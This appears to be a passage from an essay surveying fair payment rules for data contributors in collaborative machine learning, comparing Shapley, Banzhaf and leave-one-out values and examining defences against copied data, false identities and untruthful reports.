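Paying by stand-alone value would give source 2 slightly more than source 1, even though source 0 already has all of source 2's points. The Shapley value reverses the order. With three parties, the difference between two parties' Shapley values is the average of the difference between their values alone and the difference between their values when each is combined with the third party. Source 1's value is 0.0040 lower than source 2's alone and 0.0178 higher when each is combined with source 0, so its Shapley value is about 0.007 higher.

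Sim and colleagues take this as a solved problem, but their figures suggest an explanation other than redundancy. Without source 2, the Shapley values of sources 0 and 1 are 0.098 and 0.066. With two parties, the gap between Shapley values equals the gap between stand-alone values, so source 0 must be worth about 0.163 alone. Sources 0 and 2 together are worth only 0.147, so source 2's repeated points made the model worse. This is probably because the model treats a repeated point as new evidence and becomes too confident, which the paper describes as a general effect of duplication.

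If the repeated points had added nothing, the combined value of sources 0 and 2 would have stayed at about 0.163. By the same averaging, source 2 would then have kept a lead of about 0.001 over source 1. Adding source 1's 300 unique points to source 0 raises the value only from about 0.163 to 0.165, because the model had already learned nearly everything from source 0's 400 points. Although the two sources share no records, source 0's data already contains nearly all of source 1's useful information. The example shows that the Shapley value responds to repeated records that do harm, but it is weak evidence that the Shapley value rewards records for being unique.

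### "A has done nothing different"

One objection to splitting the credit concerns the moment when B joins a group that consisted of A and C:

1. A party's fair payment depends only on the data it supplied and the effort it made.
2. When B joins, A's data and effort stay the same.
3. When B joins, A's Shapley value falls from 6 to 3.

It follows that the Shapley value was unfair to A either before B joined or afterwards.

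Premise 1 can't be met when an outside buyer pays. The buyer pays 12 with or without B, so if A and C each keep their 6, nothing is left for B, although B supplied the same information as A. A rule that pays out exactly 12 and treats A and B equally must therefore reduce the payment to A or C. The scaled stand-alone rule takes 2 from both A and C. Scaled leave-one-out takes 6 from A and gives it to C. The Shapley value takes 3 from A and nothing from C, which seems reasonable, since B's arrival makes A's records replaceable and doesn't affect C's.

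The same objection has led to a different rule in research on which variables matter to a prediction. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, consider an outcome that occurs only if variable 1 is present along with at least one of variables 2 and 3. The Shapley values are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15. After variable 1 is copied three times, each of its four versions gets 0.15, while variables 2 and 3 each rise to 0.18. Similarly, if a scientist suspects that a mechanism causes a disease and therefore measures many proteins linked to that mechanism, each protein's importance would fall.

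Catav and colleagues score a variable by its largest marginal contribution to any coalition. They prove that only this score meets three conditions. A variable must score at least what it adds when all the others are present, removing other variables must never raise its score, and no score may be higher than the first two conditions require. Adding a duplicate of a variable leaves every score unchanged.

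Each hospital scores 6, and B's arrival doesn't change A's score. The scores add up to 18, which doesn't matter to a scientist scoring proteins, because calling two proteins equally important takes nothing from a third. But a buyer with 12 to spend can't pay 18. If the scores are scaled to fit that budget, each hospital gets 4, so B's arrival cuts A's and C's payments from 6 to 4.

The objection is much stronger when the hospitals pay each other and copy the model. Under the rule of Nguyen and colleagues, B's arrival leaves A 3 worse off. The three hospitals' total rises from 30 to 36, so nobody has to lose. A also has a reason to keep B out, even though B's patients would benefit and A's model would be just as good. The reply that A was never entitled to be the only seller is a claim about what sellers are owed, and the arithmetic that settled the case of the outside buyer doesn't support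 it.

Those who reject premise 1 outright say that a contribution depends on what the others have already brought. Sim and colleagues adopt this view in their 2026 definition of collaborative fairness, which requires a lower reward for a source whose data resemble the others'. In their experiments, when one of three sources submitted only half of its data, or data with added errors, the Shapley values of the other two rose. They present this as evidence of fairness. Someone who accepts premise 1 would call it unfair that a hospital earns more because its neighbour submitted poor records. Both sides expected the values to rise, so the experiment can't settle their disagreement.

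### "The group doesn't need both"

A second objection comes from C's side and would leave A and B with nothing:

1. A party has a claim on the result only if the result would have been worse without it.
2. Without A, the group would still reach 12, and the same is true without B.
3. Without C, the group would reach only 6.

So neither A nor B has a claim, and C should receive the 6 that the Shapley value gives them.

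The conclusion doesn't follow even if all the premises are true. The group loses 6 without C, so the test in premise 1 supports paying C 6, which the Shapley value already does. The test doesn't assign the other 6 to anyone. Scaling the payments gives it to C, even though C's records contain none of the information that produced it.

Premise 1 is also doubtful, because it tests A and B separately. The group loses nothing if it drops either one, but it loses 6 if it drops both. In the example of the three inputs, any two give the full 2 bits, so each input fails the test and none has a claim to the information, even though all of it came from them. Their leave-one-out values are all zero, so no scaling factor can turn them into positive payments.

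An opponent of the Shapley value can object that A's 3 comes entirely from imagined groups, since A adds something only to a group without B, and the real group includes B. *Feature Importance* (2023) raises a similar question about statistical models, arguing that it is unclear why a variable's importance in the full model should depend on how it performs in every smaller one. But leave-one-out also compares the real group with an imagined one, the group without A, so the two rules differ in which imagined groups they use. The paper adds that correlation between variables distorts the leave-one-out measure as well, so it isn't a safe alternative.

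Competition between A and B could still push down what C pays them, but a low price wouldn't show that the information contributed nothing.

### Two causes, either of which was enough

Philosophers and lawyers call the problem of A and B overdetermination. Suppose two engineers independently warn a village that a dam is failing, and either warning alone would have saved everyone. If a cause is something without which the outcome wouldn't have happened, neither engineer saved the village. Most people would find this absurd and credit both engineers.

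In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) use another test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. The first engineer's warning was enough by itself to save the village, so it forms a sufficient set of one, and it is necessary to that set because nothing is left without it. The warning is therefore a cause, and so is the other warning. By the same test, A and B are both causes of the group's having the shared information. Premise 1 of C's argument is the test that fails in cases of overdetermination.

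Braham and van Hees also measure how much each cause contributed, using a generalised version of the normalised Penrose–Banzhaf index. That index measures voting power by counting how often a voter's departure turns a winning coalition into a losing one. For the shared information alone, such a count gives A and B half each, as the Shapley value does. For the outcome "the group has the full model", the sufficient coalitions are A with C, B with C, and all three hospitals together. C is necessary in all three coalitions, while A and B are each necessary in one. The shares for A, B and C are therefore 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, or 2.4, 2.4 and 7.2 out of 12. The Shapley value for that all-or-nothing outcome gives 2, 2 and 8.

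The philosophical argument therefore supports paying both A and B, but it doesn't settle how much each should get. Some philosophers doubt that causation comes in degrees at all. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue that various other things that come in degrees can explain why people talk as if some causes contributed more than others, and that no single quantity could account for all such talk. If they are right, the Shapley value can't measure how much of the result A caused, though it could still be a good way to divide money.

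#### From marginal product to desert

The economist Amartya Sen raised a related doubt about pay in a 1982 review of a book by another economist, P. T. Bauer. Bauer held that people's incomes are normally produced by themselves and the resources they own. Sen answered that production is nearly always interdependent. He argued that marginal product helps in deciding how to use additional resources, but doesn't show how much of the total each resource produced (excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read*, 2014).

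Hospital A's marginal product in the full group is 0. This helps a funder decide whether to pay for more records like A's, but it is not evidence that the records A has already supplied did nothing. A funder who dropped both A and B because their marginal products are 0 would lose half the model's value. The marginal products in the full group also add up to only 6, although the model's total value is 12.

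The Shapley values add up to 12, but Sen's objection still applies, because no fact about the finished model makes 3 the part that A produced. In a later exchange of letters with Bauer in the New York Review of Books, Sen pointed out that people earn more partly because they own more productive resources, and that this ownership needs its own justification. For example, a hospital may hold rare records only because of its location. Asked how to treat joint production, Sen replied that it becomes a central moral question only for those who think pay should follow productivity.

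Sen's argument defeats the claim that A deserves 3 because it produced 3, but equal splitting has a more modest defence. The shared information is worth 6 to the group, it came from A and B, and nothing in the value function favours one over the other, so they should get equal shares. This defence does not depend on who produced what, but it assumes that money earned by the information should go to those who supplied it. Someone who thinks the money should go to the hospitals with the greatest need or the highest costs rejects that assumption, and calculating marginal contributions cannot settle the disagreement.

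### Agreement as confirmation

Hospitals whose patients resemble the majority have a different complaint. If ten hospitals independently record the same reaction to a drug, their agreement makes the finding more credible than any one hospital's records could. Yet the Shapley value pays each of them less because the others agree. The argument runs as follows:

1. Independent sources that agree make a result more reliable.
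2. Making a result more reliable is a contribution.
3. The more sources agree, the less the Shapley value pays each one.

On this view, the Shapley value penalises hospitals for a service they provide.

The Shapley value pays for confirmation when it makes the model more valuable. Suppose B's records confirm A's and improve the model slightly, so that A and B together are worth 7 instead of 6 and the full group is worth 13. A and B then receive 3.5 each, and the third party receives 6. A and B split the extra 1 between them, but each still gets less than the 6 it would have received as the only holder, because confirming the finding added only 1 while supplying it added 6.

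This reply works only if the value function increases when one party's data confirm what another's already indicated, and accuracy often doesn't. If A's records already lead the model to the right prediction with 60% confidence, and B's raise its confidence to 95%, accuracy (the share of correct predictions) stays the same. The log-probability score in the 2026 paper rises because it rewards confidence in the right answer and penalises confidence in the wrong one. The complaint is therefore partly about the choice of score.

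Even a good score leaves out part of the value of overlapping data. When A and B agree, the group also learns that neither has made a serious recording error. The group may want to know this before it trains anything, and may value the reassurance even if both datasets turn out to be sound. A value function that compares finished models doesn't count it. The group could pay for this check separately, at a price that needn't depend on the model's value.

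Some schemes go further and pay for agreement directly. Sim and colleagues describe a 2020 scheme by Chen, Shen and Zheng that rewards a source according to how much learning from its data improves a model's predictions of the other sources' data. Its main aim is to discourage false data, since invented records are unlikely to match what others have found. As a way of dividing credit, it has odd results. When there are only two sources, they always receive equal rewards, because each improves predictions of the other by the same amount. In the artificial test above, the sources with 400 and 300 points would receive the same reward, although their Shapley values are 0.098 and 0.066.

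Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, are each paid for how well their records predict the others'. If A's and B's records predict each other and C's are unrelated to either, A and B are paid and C gets nothing, even though C holds the only information the group can't get elsewhere. This is the reverse of the leave-one-out division.

Sim and colleagues propose a compromise for groups that have no neutral test data. Each source sets aside part of its data as a test, and the scheme pays every source the sum of its Shapley values on the other sources' tests. Hospitals that predict equally well now share the credit. A source's own test doesn't count towards its pay, because the source could otherwise rig the result. But if C's records help only with patients like C's, they would improve predictions only on C's own test. C would again receive nothing, and A and B would share whatever the scheme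 pays.

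## Copied data, false identities and untruthful reports

A market that pays each account may not be able to tell whether two accounts with the same data belong to two hospitals or one. Suppose A registers a second account, A2, and submits the same records through it. The model doesn't change and the buyer still pays 12, but three accounts now hold the shared information, so each of them has a Shapley value of 2. A collects 4 instead of 3, B's payment falls from 3 to 2, and C still gets 6.

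Agarwal and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which two sellers with identical data each receive half of the payment. If one of them enters a copy under another name, that seller's total share rises to 2/3.

### Why a copy pays

A copy adds nothing once the original is in, so in any order of arrival only the earlier of A's two names can earn anything. But A earns 6 if any of its names arrives before B, and extra names make this more likely. The probability is 1/2 with one name, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

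Han and colleagues prove this in general for value functions with diminishing returns, assuming that a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the original. Under such functions, early arrivals add more on average, and a party with more names tends to have its first copy arrive earlier. The party's total Shapley value therefore never falls as it adds copies. Each copy adds less than the one before, and the total approaches what the data are worth alone. For A that limit is 6. With ten names, A would collect about 5.5 and leave B with about 0.5.

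C can't gain this way. Its records add 6 whenever they arrive, so two names for C would get 3 each. A party gains from copying only when its data overlap with someone else's. If data are worth more together than apart, copying lowers the party's total payment, because early arrivals then add less than late ones. Suppose a model is worth 12 but needs both A's and C's records, so that each gets 6. If A enters a copy, its two names get 2 each, for a total of 4, and C gets 8.

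B can copy too. Suppose each name costs 0.25 to register, and A and B each choose the number of names that earns them the most, given what the other does. Both end up with six names. Each receives 3, the same as if both had used one name, but has spent 1.5 on registrations.

### Rules that give a copier nothing extra

Han and colleagues call a rule *replication robust* if a party and its copies together never earn more than the party earned before copying. Under the same assumptions as before, the Banzhaf and leave-one-out values are replication robust, but the Shapley value is not.

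The Banzhaf value passes because it weights every coalition equally, so each new copy halves the chance that a given name joins a coalition with no other copy in it. With two names, each earns half of what the single name did, so the total stays the same. With three, each earns a quarter, and the total falls to three quarters of the original.

Han and colleagues turn this into an exact test for any semivalue. A semivalue is robust if and only if copying never increases the total weight it gives to a party's average contributions to coalitions up to any given size. Small coalitions matter because a party with overlapping data contributes most to them. In a group of three, the Shapley value gives weights of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 to a party's average contributions to coalitions of zero, one and two others. After one copy, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the Shapley value fails the test. The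 Banzhaf value passes because its weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 both before and after copying.

Under the Banzhaf value, A's total therefore stays at 3 when it adds A2. B's payment falls to 1.5 and C's remains 6, so 1.5 of the buyer's 12 is not paid out. B loses half of its payment, compared with a third under the Shapley value. The definition of robustness covers only what the copier earns, so a rule can satisfy it and still let A reduce B's payment without reducing its own, which matters if the two hospitals are rivals.

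Someone must also decide what to do with the unpaid 1.5. If the market scales all payments up to 12, A gets about 3.4, B 1.7 and C 6.9, and copying becomes profitable again. Agarwal and colleagues prove that when sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the full amount and be robust to copying. For example, an anonymous rule must pay accounts with identical data equally, so if it pays out the full amount, two accounts get 1/2 each and three get 1/3 each. One of two sellers can then raise their share from 1/2 to 2/3 by opening a second account.

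#### Is leave-one-out robust?

The leave-one-out value satisfies the definition in an extreme way, because any party that copies its data loses its whole payment. A and B get 0 with or without copies. C gets 6, but if it entered its records twice, removing either copy would not lower the group's value, so C would get 0.

Robustness could reasonably also require that one party's copying not reduce another's payment. Leave-one-out would fail this test badly, because anyone who obtained C's records and submitted them would cut C's payment from 6 to 0. The result also assumes that copies add nothing to the model. A learning algorithm that sees a record twice may give it more weight, and a copy that still improves the model has a positive leave-one-out value. Ohrimenko and colleagues tested this with ten parties, each holding 1,000 images of one handwritten digit. As they added up to 50 copies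 of the images of 0, a simple model recognised 0s better at first and then stopped improving, and its overall accuracy fell slightly. The assumption therefore holds only roughly, and the value of the first few copies could matter under a rule that pays only for small differences.

Han and colleagues also propose a *robust Shapley value*, which reduces the weights on small coalitions just enough that no one gains by copying data. It gives A and B 2 each and C 5, so 3 of the 12 is not paid out even when everyone is honest.

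A copier could try to hide by adding a little noise to each copy. Han and colleagues show that this gains little if an altered copy adds almost no value to a coalition that already has another version. If it adds at most ε, the noise raises the copier's total by at most ε per identity.

### Cutting the pay of similar data

Agarwal and colleagues keep the Shapley value but reduce each seller's payment according to how similar its data are to everyone else's. A similarity score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical data. Seller i receives

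φᵢ × exp(−λ × the sum of its similarity scores with all other sellers).

With λ set to the natural logarithm of 2, each identical dataset on the market halves the payment. The proof covers any set of sellers and any number of copies. When many others already hold the same data, a seller can nearly double their total by adding one copy, and the halving cancels that gain. A weaker penalty of this form would not always be enough.

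If C's data are unlike the others', A and B now get 1.5 each instead of 3, although neither has copied anything. If A adds A2, then A, A2 and B each have a Shapley value of 2, which is cut to a quarter because each matches two others. A gets 1 in total and B gets 0.5.

| Rule | A, B and C, all honest | Unpaid | A (two names), B and C | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3, 3 and 6 | 0 | 4, 2 and 6 | 0 |
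| Banzhaf value | 3, 3 and 6 | 0 | 3, 1.5 and 6 | 1.5 |
| Robust Shapley value | 2, 2 and 5 | 3 | 2, 1 and 5 | 4 |
| Similarity penalty | 1.5, 1.5 and 6 | 3 | 1, 0.5 and 6 | 4.5 |
| Leave-one-out value | 0, 0 and 6 | 6 | 0, 0 and 6 | 6 |

B loses from A's copying in every row except the last, where it had nothing to lose.

Ohrimenko and colleagues object that the penalty also cuts the pay of honest parties. Agarwal and colleagues see this as an advantage because it encourages sellers to offer information that nobody else has. But the Shapley value has already split the credit for the shared information between A and B, so the penalty reduces their pay a second time for the same overlap.

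Similarity is also a poor measure of redundancy. One of the suggested scores, cosine similarity, compares two columns of numbers regardless of what the buyer wants to predict. Two shops might record almost the same customer traffic all year except during a few local festivals. If the buyer needs to forecast demand during festivals, the shops' data are valuable where they differ, yet both shops would lose nearly half their pay.

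### Charging every name a fee

In the 2019 market of Ohrimenko and colleagues, anyone who sells data must also pay for a better model, so a party that joins under two names has to buy two models.

The second model is useless to A, which could have copied the first for free. A pays 6 under each of its two names, which raises the pool from 18 to 24, and gets back about 3.7 for each. Its net payment therefore rises from 1.8 to about 4.7. B's rises from 1.8 to 2.3, and C's net gain rises from 3.6 to 7, though C did nothing.

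Ohrimenko and colleagues prove that copying is never profitable in their market if copies leave the model unchanged, extra data never make it worse, and the parties' data are complementary, meaning that a record adds at least as much to a large dataset as to a small one. The last condition excludes overlap, which is when copying is profitable under the ordinary Shapley value. They note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the hospital example, for instance, A and B overlap completely and the fee still deters A.

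The fee doesn't always deter false identities, though. Suppose A holds all the data that B and C hold together. A can train a model worth 12 alone, B and C can each train one worth 6 alone, and together B and C can train one worth 12. A's model can't improve, so A's fee is 0 whether it uses one name or two. A receives 4 from the pool under one name and 5 under two, which raises the net payment of B and C from 2 to 2.5 each.

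The 2022 payment rule of Nguyen and colleagues behaves the same way. In the original example it penalizes copying more heavily, raising A's bill from 3 to 8. But when A holds all the data, registering under a second name raises its income from 6 to 8. In both markets the deterrent is the price of an improved model, so it is weakest for the party with the best data. A flat registration charge would remove this weakness, but it would also discourage small clinics with little to sell.

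Ohrimenko and colleagues tested their market by giving an honest party images of the digits 0 and 8 and a copier images of 2 and 8. The copier then added four more identities. When the value function depended only on accuracy, the copier's combined Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell. With the market's value function, which also counts each member's gain from the model, the two values stayed equal. This is some evidence that the design copes with partial overlap, although the proof doesn't cover that case.

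### Counting evidence instead of names

A small group of hospitals can check who its members are. Sim and colleagues' 2026 mechanism assumes that each source submits only one dataset, and they suggest checking business registration numbers. This is sensible for four cancer centres that already know each other, but less useful for a market with thousands of patients or anonymous web accounts. A hospital group with several legally separate branches could also pass such a check under several names.

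#### Splitting without copying

A party can raise its payment by using false names, even if nobody copies any data. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider a model that needs all the data of two parties. If the model is worth 12, each party gets 6. One party then divides its data into two halves that are useless apart and submits them under separate names. The model now needs the data from all three names, and each name gets 4, so that party collects 8. If the model needs all the data of n parties, a party that splits its data in this way among k names multiplies its pay by nk/(n + k − 1).

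Burnat and Davidson conclude that no mechanism can pay every reported name its exact Shapley value and also prevent gains from false names. The proof is short, because in the example exact Shapley payments already reward a false name. The Banzhaf value also resists this trick. A party that splits in two still earns 6, and one that splits into more names earns less. But the Banzhaf payments to the three names total only 9, and scaling them up to 12 brings the splitter's payment back to 8.

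Overlapping data thus reward copying, and complementary data reward splitting. A defence against one does not automatically work against the other.

#### Clusters as players

Burnat and Davidson's own solution changes who counts as a player:

1. Link any two records that appear to be the same thing, using evidence such as exact matches, source identifiers or a similarity score.
2. Treat each group of linked records as one cluster, and keep a single version of anything that appears more than once.
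3. Compute the Shapley value, or another semivalue, with the clusters as players.
4. Divide each cluster's value among the names that submitted its records.

They call the results *quotient semivalues*. In the hospital example, A2's records match A's one for one, whereas B's describe other patients. The clusters are therefore {A, A2}, {B} and {C}, worth 3, 3 and 6. A's two names share 3, B loses nothing, and the buyer's 12 is fully paid out. None of the earlier rules achieves all three outcomes.

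The method succeeds here because the records show which hospital is the copier, but they don't always do so. Burnat and Davidson point out that one owner with two identical accounts submits the same thing as two independent owners of identical data. If a clinic and a hospital both honestly hold the same patients' records, the method will put them in one cluster, and only outside information about the source can show that neither is a copier.

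The rule for dividing a cluster's value among its names also matters. Burnat and Davidson prove that an owner gains nothing from false names if they leave the clusters unchanged and the owner's share of each cluster doesn't depend on how many names it uses. Splitting the value equally among names fails the second condition whenever a cluster includes another party. If the method put A, A2 and B in one cluster, A would receive two thirds of its value, as in the example of the two sellers.

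#### When the method merges the wrong parties

Merging parties by mistake can do more harm than having no defence. Suppose the software wrongly puts A and C in one cluster, which gets 9 while B gets 3. If the cluster splits its payment equally, A and C receive 4.5 each, so C loses 1.5 to A. If A adds another name, A takes 6 and C is left with 3.

Burnat and Davidson's experiments show the same danger. They simulated eight providers with 60 examples each. An attacker who duplicated its data and used extra names earned 1.74 times its honest pay under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times under the quotient version. With leave-one-out, the attacker earned 0.35 times its honest pay on average, but the standard error was 0.46, so the payments were too erratic to rely on. When they deliberately linked records from different providers with probability 0.4 and split each cluster equally among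 names, the attacker's pay rose to 2.46 times the honest level. Dividing each cluster by the number of distinct records each name supplied roughly halved the effect of the wrong links.

The quotient Shapley value with a similarity score did not stop an attacker that split its data into three parts without copying, because no records matched. The attacker earned 1.61 times its honest pay, compared with 1.60 times under the ordinary Shapley value. Only a simulated register of true owners stopped the attack. Loosening the similarity threshold made the results worse, because it linked honest providers to one another and still missed the split.

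The right similarity threshold also depends on the data. For photographs, a threshold of 0.90 or higher blocked the attack, while for news articles 0.90 or lower worked and 0.95 failed. Burnat and Davidson propose estimating a safe range before the market opens. On a set of photographs they hadn't used to develop this check, the estimated range began at 0.78, and the defence worked from 0.80 upwards. A market in hospital records would need its own test, and a mistake would harm honest hospitals with similar patients.

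### Lying while the coordinator measures contributions

A party can also manipulate its payment under its own name. To calculate Shapley values in federated learning, the coordinator asks the parties to train models on different parts of their data, but it can't see which records they use.

*Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a party can inflate the value of its data in schemes that divide each party's data into blocks, value each block separately and add up the results. The full model already exists, so the party can't change that model's value, but it can lie during the extra training runs on subsets of the blocks. It gains from a better result in a run if it owns a larger share of the blocks in that run than of all the blocks, and from a worse result if it owns a smaller share.

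Suppose a hospital has two blocks of data and a clinic has one. Each block adds 4 to the value of any model, so the hospital should get 8 and the clinic 4. When the coordinator asks for a model trained on one hospital block alone, the hospital secretly uses both, so the model is worth 8 instead of 4. When the coordinator asks for one hospital block plus the clinic's block, the hospital feeds in bad data and the model is worth nothing. The hospital's Shapley values then add up to 12 and the clinic's is 0, even though the final model hasn't changed.

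Zheng and colleagues tried such attacks in three kinds of federated learning, with data on apartment rentals, bank marketing and health. The attacker's Shapley value rose by 139%, 106% and 210% on average. The attacker's Banzhaf value also rose, by between 81% and 348%, so a rule that resists copying may still be easy to cheat in other ways.

Their remedy, *Truth-Shapley*, works in two stages. It first computes each party's Shapley value from coalitions in which every member uses its whole dataset. It then applies the Shapley formula again to divide that amount among the party's own blocks. In the example, the hospital can influence only one result that affects its total, the value of its own full dataset, and it wants that result to be as high as possible. If it believes its real data give the best model it can make, it has no reason to use anything else. False results for single blocks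 only move money between its own blocks.

Zheng and colleagues prove that Truth-Shapley is the only efficient and linear rule that satisfies versions of symmetry and the null player axiom, both for parties and for the blocks within each party. In their tests the attack had no effect on it. The guarantee applies to what a party expects given its beliefs about the others, and it assumes that the party couldn't improve its results by secretly adding, say, a public dataset. Truth-Shapley also doesn't prevent false identities. It is the ordinary Shapley value at the level of whole parties, so A and A2 would still collect 4.

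### Making honest data the best submission

A party can alter its records before handing them over. It can increase its reward by duplicating records under the 2020 model-reward scheme, which measures information gain, and a party that knows the test cases can drop records that don't help with them. Sim and colleagues therefore argue that the value of data must depend on something no party knows in advance, such as a hidden test set.

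Their 2026 mechanism uses Bayesian models, which start from agreed beliefs and update them as data arrive. The value of a coalition's data D is the log-probability score described earlier,

v = log p(T | D) − log p(T),

where T stands for the hidden test results and p for the probability that the model gives them.

On average, this score is highest when the model is as confident as the real data justify. Suppose a hospital's real records imply that each test patient has a 70% chance of responding to a drug. If the model predicts 70%, the hospital expects a score of about −0.61 per patient. If the hospital submits its records several times and the model becomes 90% confident, the expected score falls to −0.76. The model's expected accuracy is 70% in both cases, so scoring by accuracy wouldn't penalize the overconfidence.

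The argument extends to Shapley values. A party's Shapley value rises with the value of every coalition that includes it and falls with the value of every coalition that doesn't. The party can't affect the coalitions without it, so if the others are truthful, its best strategy is to submit truthful data, which maximizes the expected value of the coalitions it belongs to. Sim and colleagues also show that a party can't expect to overtake another in the ranking by lying, because the lie is expected to lower its own Shapley value at least as much as the other party's.

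Experiments tested the mechanism on several datasets with three sources each. One source tried five forms of dishonesty, such as submitting half of its data, mislabelling some of it or tripling it, and on average its Shapley value was highest when it told the truth. But when the test set contained far more random error than the model allowed for, a source could do better by withholding data or adding noise, because this made the model's predictions more cautious. This is a weakness in medicine, where the diagnoses in the test records may be wrong.

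If a buyer has a fixed budget of 12 and the market scales the payments to match, the scaling factor depends on what each party submits, and the proof no longer holds. Sim and colleagues suggest choosing the factor in advance and capping each payment. But with a cap, lying can pay as much as telling the truth. In one test with a cap of 0.06, a source received the maximum both when it reported truthfully and when it submitted its data three times.

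The mechanism also pays for honest-looking data that a source copied from another. In the earlier example with the Friedman function, source 2 earned nearly as much as source 1 with points that source 0 also held. Source 2's payment would be the same whether it had collected those points itself or copied them from source 0.

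## Whether the first holder of the information should be paid more

A dataset's value to a model doesn't depend on where the data came from. In the three-hospital example, B's records are worth 6 on their own whether B collected them in the same year as A, collected them five years later, or bought A's records and submitted them as its own. Symmetry then requires equal payments for A and B in all three cases. Many people would pay B less if it had bought the records, and some would pay it less just for collecting them later. Paying B less for either reason requires a rule based on the data's history as well as its value.

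### Averaging over fewer orders

The *asymmetric Shapley value* still averages marginal contributions, but only over the arrival orders that fit a given *precedence*, a rule about who must come before whom. If A must come before B, three of the six orders remain: A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. In each of them A adds 6, B adds 0 and C adds 6, so the division is 6, 0, 6 instead of 3, 3, 6. Adding a precedence between A and C would change nothing, because their information doesn't overlap.

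Larger groups can sort their members into ordered classes. Everyone in an earlier class arrives before everyone in a later one, and all orders within a class are equally likely. Each class's total payment is the increase in v when it joins the earlier classes, so later classes can't reduce it.

Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On Weighted Shapley Values*, combined such classes with weights for the parties inside each class. Their method fills the line from the back, choosing among the parties still waiting with probability proportional to their weights, so a party with a large weight tends to arrive late. If A has a weight of 1 and B a weight of 3, A comes before B three quarters of the time, so A gets 4.5 and B gets 1.5.

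Giving A a large weight as a reward would therefore cut its pay. This happens because Kalai and Samet had in mind joint projects that need all their members, where the last to arrive completes the project and gets the credit. They also describe a version with the orders reversed, which they recommend for sharing costs. In that version, A's payment rises with its weight. It suits A and B better because their shared information works like a cost that arises once, however many members of a group are present.

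#### What replaces symmetry

Kalai and Samet keep efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom, but replace symmetry with two conditions. The first is that nobody's payment is negative when extra data never lower v. The second, the *partnership* axiom, applies to partners, who are parties that add nothing to any coalition unless all of them take part. Partners must divide their total in the same proportions as they would if that total were the only thing at stake. *Relaxations of symmetry and the weighted Shapley values* points out that these conditions are not weaker forms of symmetry, because they neither follow from it nor relate to it.

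The axioms require a set of weights but do not specify which. Kalai and Samet suggest basing them on factors such as bargaining ability, patience or past experience. The reversed version satisfies a corresponding axiom for interchangeable parties like A and B. Kalai and Samet also prove that, with three or more parties, only the ordinary Shapley value satisfies both axioms together with efficiency, additivity, the null player axiom and the condition that everyone who can contribute gets something. A group that drops symmetry must therefore give up one of these conditions too.

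Game theorists Nowak and Radzik used a simpler substitute, which Zheng and colleagues adopted for data in 2024. Under it, two parties who add nothing without each other share in proportion to their weights if they are in the same class. If one is in an earlier class, that party gets nothing. Suppose a model worth 12 needs the records of both clinics X and Y, and X comes first. X adds 0 on arrival and Y adds 12, so Y gets everything. Precedence therefore favours the earlier party only when the data overlap, and favours the later one when they are complementary.

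### Data made from other people's data

Precedence is most clearly useful when one dataset is made from another. *Augmented data* are altered versions of existing examples, such as rotated images. *Derivative data* includes augmented data, copies, and synthetic records generated by a model trained on the originals.

Suppose company D generates synthetic records from A's. The synthetic records carry the information that A and B share and also add 1 to the value of any model.

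| Rule | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Hospitals before D | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 13 |

With precedence, D gets what it added and the hospitals lose nothing.

Zheng and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 with 500 images of handwritten digits that belonged to several creators. A packager copied the whole set once and then twice, and sold a model trained on everything. The creators' total fell with each copy under the ordinary Shapley value but stayed the same under the asymmetric value, where the packager was credited only with the slight change in accuracy that the copies caused. The creators' total under the asymmetric value also stayed the same when the packager added altered images that improved the model.

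Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, extended the method to services such as removing duplicates. In 100 simulated markets, they added two rounds of exact copies to the original data. The originals' share under the ordinary Shapley value fell to a half and then to a third, while the asymmetric value left it unchanged. When they added new examples of an underrepresented category, which improved the model, the ordinary value gave these examples almost nothing and credited most of the gain to the originals. A payment rule that ignores precedence can therefore underpay derivative data as well as overpay them.

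In another 100 markets, two contributors supplied digit images, a service removed duplicates, and a final party copied the cleaned data. The model's accuracy was 0.38 higher than guessing. The ordinary Shapley value gave the copier about 0.14 of this gain and the service almost nothing, though the service had improved the model and the copier had not.

The case for paying the service its full increment is less clear than the case against the copier. Suppose raw data are worth 6 and a check of their labels adds 2. If the check is worth nothing by itself, the Shapley value gives 7 to the data and 1 to the check, whereas precedence gives 6 and 2. Zheng, Huang and colleagues object that computing the Shapley value requires somebody to invent a value for a label check without any labels. But the extra 2 depends on the data as much as on the check, so giving all of it to the later party is a choice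 about how to divide a joint gain, as with clinics X and Y.

#### Longer chains of copying

Two classes, originals and derivatives, don't capture every history. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, allow any set of links that doesn't form a loop, and add weights for considerations such as trust or legal risk. They simulated eight providers with 100 images each. An owner held the original images, and another provider made altered versions of them. Four more generated synthetic images from those two sets. A copier took half its images from the owner and half from the altered set, and a "poisoner" did the same but scrambled the labels.

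The ordinary Shapley value gave the copier too much. A simple rule that put the originals before everything else still gave the copier a positive value, because it treated the copier and the provider of the altered images as equals. With the full history, the copier's value could be negative. Heavier weights further reduced the payments to the copier and the poisoner. Lee and colleagues also gave the altered images a heavier weight, because they expected rotated pictures to be less useful for the test. Test accuracy already measures usefulness, so this weight risks penalising the same data twice.

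#### Choosing data is a different problem

Both papers on asymmetric values also report that these values help in choosing data. In the 2025 paper, an organisation owned a dataset and could add examples derived from it. Across 300 simulated markets with three kinds of data, adding the examples that the asymmetric value ranked highest generally improved accuracy more than adding those ranked highest by the ordinary Shapley value or leave-one-out. These results are good evidence about which data to acquire next but little evidence about fair pay, since a buyer who already has A's records has no use for B's, whether or not B deserves a share of what the group has earned.

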